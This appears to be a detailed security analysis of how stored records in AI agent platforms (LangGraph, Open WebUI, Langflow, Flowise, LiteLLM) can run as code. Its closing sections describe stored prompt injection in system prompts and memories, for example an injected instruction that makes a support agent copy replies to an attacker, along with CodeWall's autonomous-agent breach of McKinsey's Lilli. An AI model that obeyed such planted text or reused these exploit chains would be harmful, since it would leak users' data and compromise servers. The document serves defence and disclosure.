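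LangChain likely leaves strict mode off by default for compatibility. UiPath, which sells automation software, supplies types that developers use to pause a LangGraph run until a task is finished. These types end up in checkpoints, so users see warnings when they resume a run. The forum post *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* explains that UiPath cannot simply register its own types, because passing any list makes the loader strict about everything else, and users' unlisted types would then come back as dictionaries. If LangChain made strict mode the default, applications with undeclared types could fail in the same way, perhaps in the middle of runs that were waiting for someone's approval. LangChain recommends strict mode for new applications, which have no saved runs to break.

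### Can the JSON path still run code?

Porat's report of 11 June 2026 mentions LangGraph's JSON decoder only briefly, saying that the LangGrinch research had covered it and that it "does not lead to code execution". But PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), an advisory on a further flaw in that decoder, says that this flaw could. PyPA's entry dates from July, but GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2026-48775), was public by 16 June, five days after Porat's report. GitHub had reserved the CVE number in May.

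The two statements appear to concern different code. LangGraph's decoder first tries to rebuild objects in LangGraph's own format, then passes the rest to the langchain-core loader. The LangGrinch research examined that loader, which builds only allowed classes. The June advisory concerns LangGraph's own format, which was also the source of the flaw that LangChain disclosed in November 2025.

The answer also depends on the version. Before 3.0, the JSON path led to code execution, as LangChain's demonstration proved, so an attacker with a forged row could have used JSON as easily as MessagePack. By the time Porat contacted LangChain, version 3.0 had blocked that path under the default settings, so Porat's remark was reasonable for an up-to-date installation. It was still stronger than the LangGrinch findings justified, because Cyata had suspected a direct route to code execution and found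 an indirect one.

For versions 3.0 to 4.1.0, nobody has publicly shown code execution through JSON. LangChain knew of no practical attack and does not explain how a record would get past the default rule against custom types. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment, included in GitHub's record, found no sign of exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. It is sensible to treat the risk as unproven and install 4.1.1, which fixes the flaw. Some security scanners may not flag older versions because GitHub's record misspells the library's name as "langraph-checkpoint".

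After the fix, the loader can build an object only by calling its type's default constructor with the arguments stored in the record. Older records could apparently specify other methods, including one that skipped validation. That method was useful as a fallback for Pydantic models, which are Python objects that check their values when created. If a developer had added a required field since the checkpoint was saved, the old values would fail the check, but the fallback could still restore them. However, allowing records to specify more methods also lets an attacker reach more code. Since the fix, some checkpoints from before October 2025 that depended on this fallback load as plain dictionaries.

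### What an allowlist can guarantee

An allowlist can prevent a record from making the loader call a function or build a type the developer never approved. This works only if the loader checks every name before calling anything and no other format or hook lets a record bypass the check.

However, the approved types can still do harm. LangChain's *load*, the current documentation for the langchain-core loader, warns that the allowlist does not sandbox allowed classes or limit the arguments they receive. For example, a record could set up a language model connection with the address of an attacker's server, and the agent would then send its requests there. LangChain considers this expected behaviour, because the loader is restoring the configuration as written, and tells developers to treat such records as "executable configuration".

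The length of the list therefore matters. In May 2026, LangChain disclosed that some older parts of its framework loaded data with the longest list available. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), this let an attacker create objects of any class that LangChain trusted, but not arbitrary Python objects. Debian's *CVE-2026-44843* lists the fixed versions as 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph checkpoint==4.1.0* shows that LangGraph's developers also specified which objects its JSON decoder may pass to the langchain-core loader. According to LangChain's documentation, the shorter list that LangChain made the default after LangGrinch is also unsafe for untrusted data. For such data, LangChain recommends allowing only chat messages or specific classes the developer has chosen.

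Even with a very short list of allowed types, the loader can't check whether a record's contents are true. An attacker who controls the expense agent's checkpoint could supply a claim for a much larger amount and a message in which the manager approves it. Both types are on the list, so strict mode would load them without a warning. Rebuilding a file path is also harmless, but if a later node deletes the file at that path, the attacker has chosen which file to delete. To catch such changes, the program would need evidence of who wrote the record, such as a signature.

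## Tools and workflow graphs stored as source code

An allowlist suits checkpoints because their loader needs only a limited number of types. It does not help when the record is a program, such as a tool definition that contains source code.

### How Open WebUI stores and runs a tool

Open WebUI is a chat application that organisations run on their own servers and connect to language models of their choice. Its user guide *Extensibility* describes two kinds of Python add-on. Tools give the model new abilities, such as looking up a deal in a company's sales records. Functions change the platform itself, for example by adding a model provider or filtering every message. Both run inside the Open WebUI process.

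According to Open WebUI's *Security Policy*, only administrators can create functions. Administrators can also create tools, but other users need the workspace.tools permission, which is off by default. The developers consider granting it equivalent to giving the user shell access, meaning the ability to run any command on the server. An administrator can easily grant it too widely because, according to Open WebUI's *Permissions*, a user has a permission if any of their groups has it, and no other group can take it away.

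Suppose a member of the sales team has this permission and writes the lookup tool. When they save it, the server immediately runs the source code to obtain the object the code defines, before any model has called the tool. If the source begins with a list of Python packages, the server installs those first. The server stores the source as plain text in the "content" column of the "tool" table.

The server reads that row again when a chat uses the tool. In a copy of the loader's source code from March 2026, Open WebUI compares the text in the database with the text it last ran. It reuses the tool in memory if the two match and runs the new text if they differ. An edit therefore takes effect without a restart, and the loader doesn't check who made it or look for a signature.

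The tool's code has the same access as the rest of the Open WebUI server, and in the default container it runs as root, the account with full privileges. Operators who don't need tools or functions can turn them off with the ENABLE_PLUGINS setting.

All the permission checks happen when someone saves a tool, so a gap in them is serious. GCVE's *GHSA-P4FX-23FQ-JFG6* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one (CVE-2026-45395). Creating a tool required the workspace.tools permission, but editing one required only write access to that tool, which its owner could give to a colleague. A colleague whom the administrator did not trust to run code could therefore replace the tool's source code, and the server would run it. The person who reported the flaw demonstrated this on the default container and gained root access. Open WebUI fixed it in version 0.9.5.

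### Reaching the tool editor through someone else's account

An attacker without the permission can try to take over an account that has it. Simonovich (2026) describes a way to do this in *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution*, a report for the security company Cato Networks. The attack uses a vulnerability (CVE-2025-64496) in Direct Connections, a feature that lets users connect their own accounts to a model server of their choice.

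The attacker sets up a malicious model server and persuades a user to add its address to Open WebUI, perhaps by advertising free access to an expensive model. When the user sends a message, the server returns an event containing JavaScript, which the Open WebUI page runs in the user's browser. The script sends the attacker the user's session token, a string that Open WebUI accepts as proof that the user has logged in. With the token, the attacker can read the user's chats and documents without knowing the password.

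If the account has the workspace.tools permission, the attacker can also create a tool containing their own code, and the server will run it. In NVD's entry for *CVE-2025-64496*, the last step uses a function instead of a tool, which would also work but would require an administrator's account. According to Simonovich's timeline, tests on 5 November 2025 confirmed the attack with an administrator's token.

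The attack worked only if an administrator had enabled Direct Connections, which is off by default, and the victim had added the attacker's server. Simonovich reported the flaw on 8 October 2025. The first fix was incomplete, but version 0.6.35 blocks these events when they come from a Direct Connections server.

Updating Open WebUI does not cancel a token that was already stolen. Tokens currently last four weeks by default, and signing out cancels a token only if the server uses Redis. Changing the password ends all of the account's sessions, but any tool the attacker saved would presumably stay in the database, so an administrator would also need to review the stored tools.

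GitLab's *CVE-2026-59216* (2026) describes a second way to reach the same feature, without a malicious model server or a stolen token. Open WebUI can send code to run in a user's browser. The request specifies which browser session should receive the code. Before version 0.10.0, the server checked only that the session was connected, not that it belonged to the person making the request.

Anyone who could read a shared note, including an attacker with an ordinary account, could see the session identifiers of everyone who had it open. The attacker could share a note with an administrator, wait for them to open it, and send code to the administrator's browser. The code would use the administrator's login to create a function, thereby running the attacker's Python on the server. According to CraftedSignal's *Open WebUI*, a summary of the advisory, a demonstration against version 0.9.6 gained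 root access.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-59214* describes a third path, in which the attacker shares a chat containing code and a privileged user clicks "Run". The fixes for these flaws protect accounts but don't change the loader, because Open WebUI's developers want it to run whatever a privileged user saves.

In all of these demonstrations, the attacker saved the code through Open WebUI's normal interface. None of the reports describes a test of changing the database directly, but the loader's source strongly suggests that this would have the same effect. An attacker who could write to the "tool" table could replace the text in the content column and wait for a chat to use that tool. The loader would then detect the change and run the new code. Neither workspace.tools nor the administrator check would prevent this, because both apply only to requests made through the application.

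A change made directly in the database might also be harder to notice. Open WebUI keeps a version of a tool each time it is saved, and an administrator can compare and restore these versions. A direct change would bypass the save function, so it might not appear in that history. A forged row could also work in theory, but only if the query that fetches tools had a SQL injection flaw, and none of these reports describes one.

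### Langflow

In Langflow, an open-source visual editor for agents, a workflow graph is called a "flow". Each component's record in the graph includes Python source code as well as settings. The security company depthfirst (2026) explains that the server runs each component's source code to prepare a flow.

According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), the server executes a component's top-level statements while it is still building the graph. An attacker's code can therefore run even if the flow never starts.

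The advisory concerns a flaw in public flows (CVE-2026-33017). A Langflow user can publish a flow, such as a demonstration chatbot, so that visitors can run it without logging in. The visitor's browser sends the flow's identifier, and the server should load that flow from the database. But if the request also contained a complete flow, the server used that one instead. An attacker who knew the identifier of any public flow could send a flow containing their own code, and the server would run it without a sandbox.

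Under Langflow's default settings, the attacker could publish a flow instead of having to find a public one, because a setting called AUTO_LOGIN gave any visitor an administrator's session without a password.

The security company Sysdig set up deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers to attract attackers. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attempt to exploit the flaw just under 20 hours after the advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. Over 48 hours, attempts came from six internet addresses, some of which probably belonged to the same person. Most of the early requests only tested whether code would run. Later ones listed the server's files and copied its environment variables.

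Sysdig's figures come from decoy servers, so they don't show how many real servers attackers took over. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March. The 20 hours are weak evidence for Sysdig's view that attackers can now quickly build an exploit from a description alone, because the advisory included a complete demonstration and depthfirst had explained the same weakness in a post dated 10 February.

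NVD lists 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but a later record for the same route, OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), lists 1.9.2, so an operator should install 1.9.2 or later.

In this attack, the code came from the request, so the attacker did not need to control the database. The advisory recommended ignoring any flow in the request and always loading the stored one. This is the right fix for public flows, but it makes the server depend entirely on the database for the code it runs. On a server that allows custom code, someone who can change a stored flow could presumably run commands as soon as a visitor opened it.

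A later flaw, CVE-2026-9135, comes closer to demonstrating this. When Langflow's option to block custom components is on, the server checks the main source code of each component in a flow. According to *CVE-2026-9135*, an entry on the website of the security company Rapid7, the server failed to check other fields where one type of component stored generated Python code meant to guard a tool. A logged-in user could put code in those fields and save the flow. The code stayed in the database until an agent called the tool, and then it ran on the server.

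The attacker in that case still saved the record through the application, but the code ran later, from the stored flow, on a server whose operator had forbidden custom code. IBM's security bulletin *Policies Component Dynamic CodeInput Fields Bypass Custom Component Validation* adds that an attacker could combine the flaw with a tool for editing components to put code in other customers' flows on the same server. An attacker with direct write access to the flow table could have filled in the same unchecked fields.

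### Flowise

Flowise is another visual editor for agents. Its CustomMCP component connects an agent to an MCP server, a program that provides tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The user enters the connection settings in a field that, unlike the code field of a Langflow component, is supposed to contain only data.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) reports that Flowise passed the settings to a function meant to produce valid JSON. That function handed the text to JavaScript's Function constructor, which treats any text it receives as a program. Any JavaScript in the field therefore ran with the full privileges of the Flowise server. NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) confirms the mechanism and lists version 3.0.5 as vulnerable.

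The network security company SonicWall reports in its alert *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* that attackers could exploit the flaw without logging in, and that some already had. It lists the severity as 10 out of 10 and says that version 3.0.6 is not affected.

In the attack SonicWall describes, the attacker sends the settings in a request to the component's API. A saved workflow would normally contain the same settings, so an attacker who changed the workflow's database row could have achieved the same effect on a vulnerable server. This inference is less certain than the one about Open WebUI, because none of these accounts covers how Flowise loads a saved workflow's settings.

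Flowise's developers could remove this behaviour without taking a feature away from users, because a server can read an address and a few options from JSON without executing anything. (Settings for MCP servers may also contain commands that the agent framework is meant to run, which is harder to fix.) Open WebUI and Langflow can't do the same with their code fields, because users write code there to have it run.

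### Is running stored code a flaw?

In October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme at the security company Trend, reported Open WebUI's tool loader as a flaw. Open WebUI closed the report the next day. The programme published its findings in January 2026 as *(0Day) Open WebUI load_tool_module_by_id Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which states that the loader does not properly validate a user's text before executing it as Python. On the same day, it published a similar advisory about Langflow, *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The Open WebUI flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8.

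In *CVE-2026-0766* (2026), Open WebUI's developers explain why they closed the report and admit that they should have given their reasons earlier. They argue that a user who writes a tool is asking the server to run a program, so there is nothing to validate. They compare tools to the cells of a Jupyter notebook, a common data analysis environment where users write and run code. They also say the score wrongly assumed an attacker with low privileges, since only administrators and users with workspace.tools can reach the loader. The Zero Day Initiative accepted this analysis in July and withdrew the CVE on 2 September 2026.

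The developers are right that no general check of the source code could reliably tell a malicious tool from a legitimate one. A legitimate sales tool reads a secret key, connects to another server and returns customer data, and a malicious tool could do the same with a different address. The Zero Day Initiative's advice to restrict who can interact with the product was also close to what Open WebUI already recommended.

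But the withdrawal settled only whether a trusted user may run code through the interface. The loader runs the code stored in the row, and other people may be able to change that row. In a large organisation, they might include a database administrator, a contractor who restores backups, or the owner of another application that shares the database login. These people could read or falsify data in most applications, but in Open WebUI they could also run commands on the application's server, even though no Open WebUI administrator has given them that right.

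Open WebUI's developers don't dispute that this is possible. Their policy excludes attackers who can already write to the data volume where installed plugins are stored, so protecting that storage is the operator's job. Their *Supply Chain and Security Scanners* also makes the operator responsible for isolation. This division of work is reasonable if one administrator runs the application and its data on one machine, but less so if a different team runs the database and doesn't know that one of its text columns contains programs.

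Someone who can write to an application's database can often make themselves an administrator, as attackers tried to do with Drupal, and then use the normal interface. Moving the source code of tools out of the database would therefore achieve little if an administrator could still add code through a web page. Write access to either the tools table or the accounts table can give an attacker control of the server, so an operator would have to protect both.

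This reply shows that the problem extends beyond one table. In Open WebUI, a stolen administrator account gives the attacker control of the server unless the operator has turned the feature off. That is why flaws in model connections, shared notes and shared chats could all lead to remote code execution. In an application that lets administrators choose only from tools installed with the software, a stolen administrator account can do a lot of damage inside the application, but it doesn't automatically give the attacker control of the server. Open WebUI's developers have fixed several of the flaws and can fix the others, but the next one that exposes a privileged account will probably also lead to remote code execution.

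Langflow's position used to be harder to defend because it gave the same power to far more people. Langflow's *Security* calls the product a code execution platform and says it does not isolate users who share a process. One version of Langflow's *Block custom components* said that any regular user of a shared server could save a flow with custom code and have the server run it, and called this expected behaviour, "not a defect". In version 1.9, the option to block custom code was in beta and off by default.

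Langflow's developers have since changed the default. According to a newer version of the same page, only administrators may write component code unless the operator decides otherwise, and upgrading applies this rule to existing servers too. Regular users can still use existing components. The change addresses the most obvious objection, that ordinary users should not control the server. But it only restricts who may write code through the application, so a direct change to a stored flow would bypass the check.

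Open WebUI can also use tools without storing their source code. An administrator can run a tool as a separate service on another machine, and Open WebUI then needs only a record of the tool's description and network address. An attacker who changed that record could redirect the agent's requests, and any data in them, to their own server, but could not use it to run Python inside Open WebUI. The operator has to maintain a second service, which is probably why Open WebUI says most users start with tools that run in the main process and "require no extra setup".

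## Prompt templates and tool-server settings that run as code

A tool definition written in Python is obviously a program. A prompt template looks like text, and an MCP server entry looks like a few settings, but both can also run code on the server. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, had a serious flaw in how it handled each until April 2026.

LiteLLM handles traffic between a company's applications, including its agents, and language model providers. It offers a single interface to more than 100 providers, according to *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis by the security firm Bishop Fox. An administrator stores the company's provider credentials in LiteLLM and issues each user or application a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models. LiteLLM keeps records of these keys in a PostgreSQL database.

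### Prompt templates

A prompt template is a prompt with gaps. A company might write "Answer this question from CUSTOMER about PRODUCT", and the program fills in the two names before each call. LiteLLM fills the gaps with Jinja, a template language for Python. A gap can also hold an expression that looks up part of an object or calls a function, and Jinja evaluates it while producing the text.

These expressions work on live Python objects, whose internal attributes link them to other parts of the program. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026), a security team's account of its attacks on LiteLLM, explains that an expression can follow these links from one of Jinja's standard helper objects to functions that start other programs. Jinja has a sandboxed version that blocks such attributes, but LiteLLM used the ordinary one. LiteLLM did turn on automatic escaping, which makes the finished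 text safe to put in a web page. Escaping doesn't prevent this attack, because the expression runs before there is any text to escape.

LiteLLM lets users test a prompt template by sending it to the server, and CVE-2026-42203 is a flaw in that feature. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-XQMJ-J6MV-4862* (2026), the server rendered these templates without a sandbox and checked only that the caller had a valid key. Anyone with a virtual key could therefore run code inside the LiteLLM process. The code runs while the server is preparing the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model.

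The template in this attack comes from the request, not from the database. A saved template would be just as dangerous if LiteLLM rendered it the same way. The advisory says the fix changed "the prompt template renderer", which suggests that saved prompts used it too, but neither the advisory nor STAR Labs describes testing one. GitLab's *CVE-2024-2952* (2024) describes an older flaw in which LiteLLM loaded a template from the configuration file for a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. An attacker who supplied a malicious file could run code on the server.

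A sandbox is the right fix for templates, but its design matters. LiteLLM also lets administrators write guardrails, which are checks on requests and responses, in Python. It ran this code in a sandbox that searched the text for forbidden words and removed Python's built-in functions. STAR Labs escaped by using helper functions that LiteLLM gave the code, which still had links to the removed functions. Jinja's sandbox checks attributes as it evaluates each expression, which is harder to evade than a search for forbidden words. STAR Labs reports no way around Jinja's sandbox, and its later attacks used MCP servers.

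### MCP server entries

If an MCP server runs on another machine, the gateway's entry for it needs little more than an address. The gateway can also start an MCP server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. The entry must then contain the command to run, its arguments and any environment variables.

Suppose an administrator wants agents to be able to read a folder of documents. The entry names a program that reads files and gives it the folder's path, and LiteLLM runs the command. LiteLLM would also run a program that deletes files if the entry named one. Flowise ran settings as code because its developers had chosen the wrong function to read them, but a LiteLLM entry is supposed to name a command, so reading it more carefully would not stop LiteLLM from running a harmful one.

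LiteLLM allowed only administrators to save such an entry, but other users could test an unsaved one. According to the project's advisory on CVE-2026-42271, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), two test endpoints (addresses that accept requests from other programs) took a complete entry from anyone with a valid key. LiteLLM then ran the entry's command to test the connection. Open WebUI had a similar gap because it required a special permission to create a tool but not to edit one.

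Since version 1.83.7, both test endpoints have required the administrator role. STAR Labs also found that this version has an allowlist of programs an entry may start, including Python and Node. The list offers little protection because these programs run whatever code their arguments contain. A comment in LiteLLM's source code describes this as an "accepted residual risk" because only administrators can use the endpoints.

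LiteLLM can also run a command stored in a saved MCP server entry. STAR Labs demonstrated this on version 1.83.10 by saving an entry with an administrator's key and then requesting a health check of that server. Someone who could write to the table of MCP servers could presumably do the same without the key.

### How the database could supply a key

In the LangGraph chain, the database query returned the bytes that ran the command. In an attack on LiteLLM's test endpoints, the attacker's request contains the template or command, and the database could supply the key that makes the server accept the request.

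The attacker might obtain that key through CVE-2026-42208, a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks keys. LiteLLM normally converts the virtual key an application sends into a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into a long random key, and looks up that hash in the database. It rejects any text that lacks the usual prefix of a virtual key. But from version 1.81.16, the code that recorded a rejected request also tried to look up details of the key, and it put the caller's original text directly into the query. An attacker without an account could therefore reach the database by sending SQL without that prefix in place of a key.

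The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), warns that an attacker could read the database and perhaps change it. Bishop Fox found, however, that the server answers each of the attacker's requests with the same error message, so the attacker never sees the query's results. The attacker can only infer the data by making the database pause when a condition is true and timing the response. Copying a table this way is slow because it takes many requests, and the table of virtual keys contains only hashes, which an attacker can't use in place of the keys.

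A usable credential may be elsewhere in the database. *CVE-2026-42208*, a report for Sysdig (Clark, 2026), notes that a settings table can hold the gateway's environment variables, which typically include the master key. Anyone with that key controls the whole gateway. Bishop Fox found that LiteLLM's database account had full privileges in a standard Docker installation, so an attacker could presumably alter key records as well as read them.

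Miggo, which sells protection against such attacks, says it completed the chain in its own laboratory by recovering virtual keys through the SQL injection, using them to reach the template endpoint, and running code in LiteLLM's container. It does not explain how it got usable keys from a table of hashes. It also says the attack takes two requests, which is hard to reconcile with the many timed requests that Bishop Fox describes. The chain is plausible, particularly where the master key is in the database, but it is hard to tell from Miggo's account how easily it would work against an ordinary installation.

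runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research indicating that the vulnerable code in this chain runs only after the server has handled some legitimate traffic. Any gateway in regular use would have done so. The report adds that LiteLLM's official containers run the process as root.

STAR Labs found another way in that relied on the database being unreachable. LiteLLM has an optional setting that lets it keep accepting requests when it cannot reach the database. With this setting on, version 1.82.3 treated callers as administrators during an outage without checking their keys. An attacker could cause the outage by overloading the database with requests. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed this.

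### The first attempts on the SQL injection

Clark describes the first attempts that Sysdig observed against CVE-2026-42208. All the times are in UTC.

| Time in April 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes the advisory on its own project page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory appears in the global GitHub Advisory Database |
| 26 April, 04:24 | The first injection attempt arrives |
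| 26 April, 04:24 to 04:45 | One internet address makes 17 attempts |
| 26 April, 05:06 | A second address repeats the attack, then tries the key-management endpoints without a key |

The first attempt came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory reached the global database. The requests came from two addresses on the same network and used the same software, so Clark thinks one operator was behind them. The operator targeted the three tables that hold the virtual keys, the credentials for model providers, and the settings with the environment variables, but ignored the tables of users and teams. After trying one table's name in lower case, the operator switched to LiteLLM's exact capitalisation, which Clark takes as a sign that they had read the project's database schema or had help from a language model.

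Sysdig did not see the operator use a stolen key, create a new one or reuse a provider's credentials. Clark concludes that the operator either failed to get a usable key or chose not to exploit it.

Bishop Fox's analysis makes it much more likely that the attempts failed. The requests Clark lists all begin with the usual prefix of a virtual key, and LiteLLM hashes any text with that prefix before it reaches the query. They also try to add the secrets to the query's results, which the server never sends back. If Bishop Fox is right about both points, these requests could not have stolen anything. Clark's evidence shows that someone was looking for the secrets in LiteLLM's database within 36 hours. Bishop Fox itself repeats the claim that attackers had a working exploit by then, but Clark's evidence doesn't support it.

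The 36 hours are counted from when the advisory reached the global database, almost four days after it appeared on LiteLLM's project page. The fix was available even earlier, in a release that Bishop Fox dates to 18 April. A team that installed new releases within a week would have had the fix before the first attempt.

Other attackers may have had more success. CISA added CVE-2026-42208 to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, according to thrunt's copy of the entry, *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability*.

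### Attacks on the MCP endpoints

CISA added the MCP flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to the same list on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to act. In MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, CISA describes exploitation as active and the technical impact as total. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reported on 9 June that no details of the attacks were available.

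The security company Wiz later gave some independent support in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. This report on decoy servers says attackers exploited the MCP test endpoints.

An attacker may not have needed a key. LiteLLM handles web requests with Starlette, a Python framework that had its own flaw, CVE-2026-48710, also known as BadHost. The Host header in a web request names the site the sender wants to reach. GCVE (2026) explains that Starlette used this header to reconstruct the request's full address without checking that it was valid. A malformed header could make the reconstructed address point to a different page from the one the server would deliver. If a program used the reconstructed address to decide whether a caller had to log in, an attacker could make a protected page look like a public one.

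Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers confirmed this combination against LiteLLM on 1 June. They could run commands on the server without credentials, so they did not need the SQL injection. Horizon3.ai rates the combination 10 out of 10, while the MCP flaw alone scores 8.7 because it requires at least an ordinary user's key.

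CISA added the Starlette flaw to its list on 2 September and noted that attackers could combine it with CVE-2026-42271. That confirms that attackers have exploited both flaws, but not that they have used them together. Help Net Security had also found no confirmation of combined use in June.

### Which link each fix breaks

| Change | First fixed version | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The key check binds the caller's text as a parameter | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Getting a key through SQL injection |
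| The template renderer uses a sandbox | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Turning a template into running code |
| The MCP test endpoints require the administrator role | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Running a command with an ordinary user's key |
| Starlette validates the Host header | Starlette 1.0.1 | Reaching protected endpoints without a key |
| LiteLLM corrects a related flaw in its own login check | LiteLLM 1.84.0 | Reaching protected endpoints without a key |

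Each of the first three changes would have stopped at least one of the attacks, but only the sandbox removes the dangerous behaviour. Someone who obtains an administrator's key can still run commands through an MCP entry. The updates also don't invalidate keys that an attacker has already copied. Clark advises operators whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to replace every virtual key, master key and provider credential stored in it.

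Operators need to check the version of Starlette separately. LiteLLM 1.83.7 came out more than five weeks before BadHost was publicly disclosed, so installing it in April would not necessarily have included the corrected version of Starlette. Horizon3.ai dates the LiteLLM fix to 8 May, which is the date of the CVE record rather than the release. Version 1.83.7 also contained a login flaw fixed in 1.84.0. LiteLLM's login check relied on the address that Starlette had reconstructed, according to *CVE-2026-49468* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

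LiteLLM told operators who could not update immediately to block the test endpoints at a proxy in front of the server, as a workaround for the MCP and template flaws. For the SQL injection, it suggested turning off error logging in the database, which stops the code that handles rejected keys from running the query. Bishop Fox warns that this may not be enough if the operator runs Python in its optimised mode. The test for the key's prefix is an assertion, a kind of check that Python skips in that mode, so the attacker's text could reach the query by another route. Bishop Fox found this route by reading the source code and did not test it.

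The restriction on MCP endpoints made an administrator's key more valuable. While preparing for the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, STAR Labs still managed to run commands in several later releases, starting with an ordinary user's key. In version 1.83.7, the researchers combined small flaws to give their own account the administrator role. In version 1.83.10, they created an invitation for the administrator's account and used it to collect that account's key. Dholakia and Jaffer had recommended version 1.83.10 in *Security Update*, LiteLLM's statement on the SQL injection. That version fixed the SQL injection but was not safe against a user with an ordinary key.

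The attack on version 1.83.14 did depend on a stored record. LiteLLM let ordinary users attach logging-service settings to a virtual key, including the service's address and login secret. A setting could refer to one of the LiteLLM server's environment variables instead of containing the secret itself. STAR Labs saved the address of an outside server and a reference to the variable that held the master key. When the researchers used the virtual key, LiteLLM loaded the settings from its database, replaced the reference with the master key, and sent the key to the outside server. With the master key, they could create an MCP entry that ran a command. LangGrinch had exposed environment variables in much the same way.

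LiteLLM's developers had blocked such references on 13 April in settings that arrived with a request to a model, but not in settings that LiteLLM read back from its database. Their next fix rejects a reference when a user tries to save it, but STAR Labs found that the build used at the contest in May did not yet include this change. A check during saving would presumably miss references that users had saved earlier or that an attacker had written directly to the database.

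## Altered prompts and memories that steer the agent's tools

LiteLLM ran the attacker's code while rendering a template, before any model received the text. An ordinary system prompt or memory contains nothing for the server to execute, but an attacker who alters one can still cause actions because the program gives the text to the model, which chooses the tools to call.

Suppose a company's support agent can search tickets and send email, and the company keeps the agent's system prompt in a database. An attacker adds an instruction to the prompt to copy every reply to an outside address. The program loads the prompt as usual, and the model may call the email tool with the attacker's address as an extra recipient. The tool works as its developer intended, and the attacker has added no code to the server.

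An altered memory can have the same effect, and an attacker may be able to plant one without access to the database, because agents save much of what they read. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) calls this cross-session stored prompt injection. The attacker's influence has to persist in saved state, enter the model's input in a later session, and change what the model does. The saved text doesn't have to match the original, so an agent that summarises a malicious web page in different words may still store the instruction.

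### When steering becomes code execution

Text can lead to remote code execution only if the model can run commands. Coding agents usually can, because they have to install packages and run tests. If an agent can only search documents, an altered prompt could make it give false answers or reveal what it can read, but could not make it start a program.

A flaw in a tool can turn control of an agent's prompt into code execution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) covers Cyata's research on an MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to source code. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the server as an example for other developers. Cyata found that an attacker could use prompt injection alone to exploit the server's flaws, reach arbitrary files and, in some situations, run code. An attacker could therefore run code through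 an agent connected to this server even if the agent had no tool for running commands.

The attack works only if the model also follows the attacker's text and nothing stops the resulting tool call. A developer can require human approval for risky calls or run commands in a sandbox.

This makes the outcome much less certain than in the LangGraph chain. LangGraph's loader called whatever function was named in the forged checkpoint, regardless of which language model the application used. With altered text, success depends on the model, the wording and the user's task, and the same model may respond differently on another attempt. That uncertainty gives operators little protection if an attacker can keep trying, and it makes the problem harder to fix. A developer can remove a dangerous call from a loader and check that it is gone, but seeing a model refuse one wording doesn't show that it will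 refuse others.

### The Lilli case

Lilli is an internal AI platform that employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use for chat, document analysis and research. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company CodeWall describes how its autonomous agent broke into Lilli on 28 February 2026, starting with only a domain name.

The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to a database. Lilli's developers had bound the values but pasted the JSON field names into the SQL query, the same mistake LangChain made in the SQLite checkpointer. The database's error messages repeated the field names, which helped the agent work out the structure of the query. After 15 attempts, the agent began to receive real data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database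 within two hours.

According to CodeWall, an attacker could have accessed 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, and 95 prompt and model configurations covering 12 types of model. The configurations showed how McKinsey had instructed Lilli to behave and what it should refuse. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with one SQL statement in one request.

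CodeWall does not report rewriting a prompt or running code on McKinsey's servers. It says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their impact. The harms it describes would come through Lilli's answers, which could contain altered financial advice or put confidential information in text that a consultant might send to a client. CodeWall does not mention a tool that Lilli could use to run commands.

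CodeWall also does not explain one technical step in its claim about rewriting prompts. The flawed query was for saving searches, so an attacker would normally have needed the database to run a second statement to change a prompt stored elsewhere. Some database connections reject a second statement, and CodeWall does not show that Lilli's accepted one.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, points out that CodeWall did not publish the exact payloads, so outsiders can't confirm every row count or step. D'Angelo still finds the general account plausible because bound parameters don't protect field names, which is a well-known gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access only as reported and the data exposure only as alleged.

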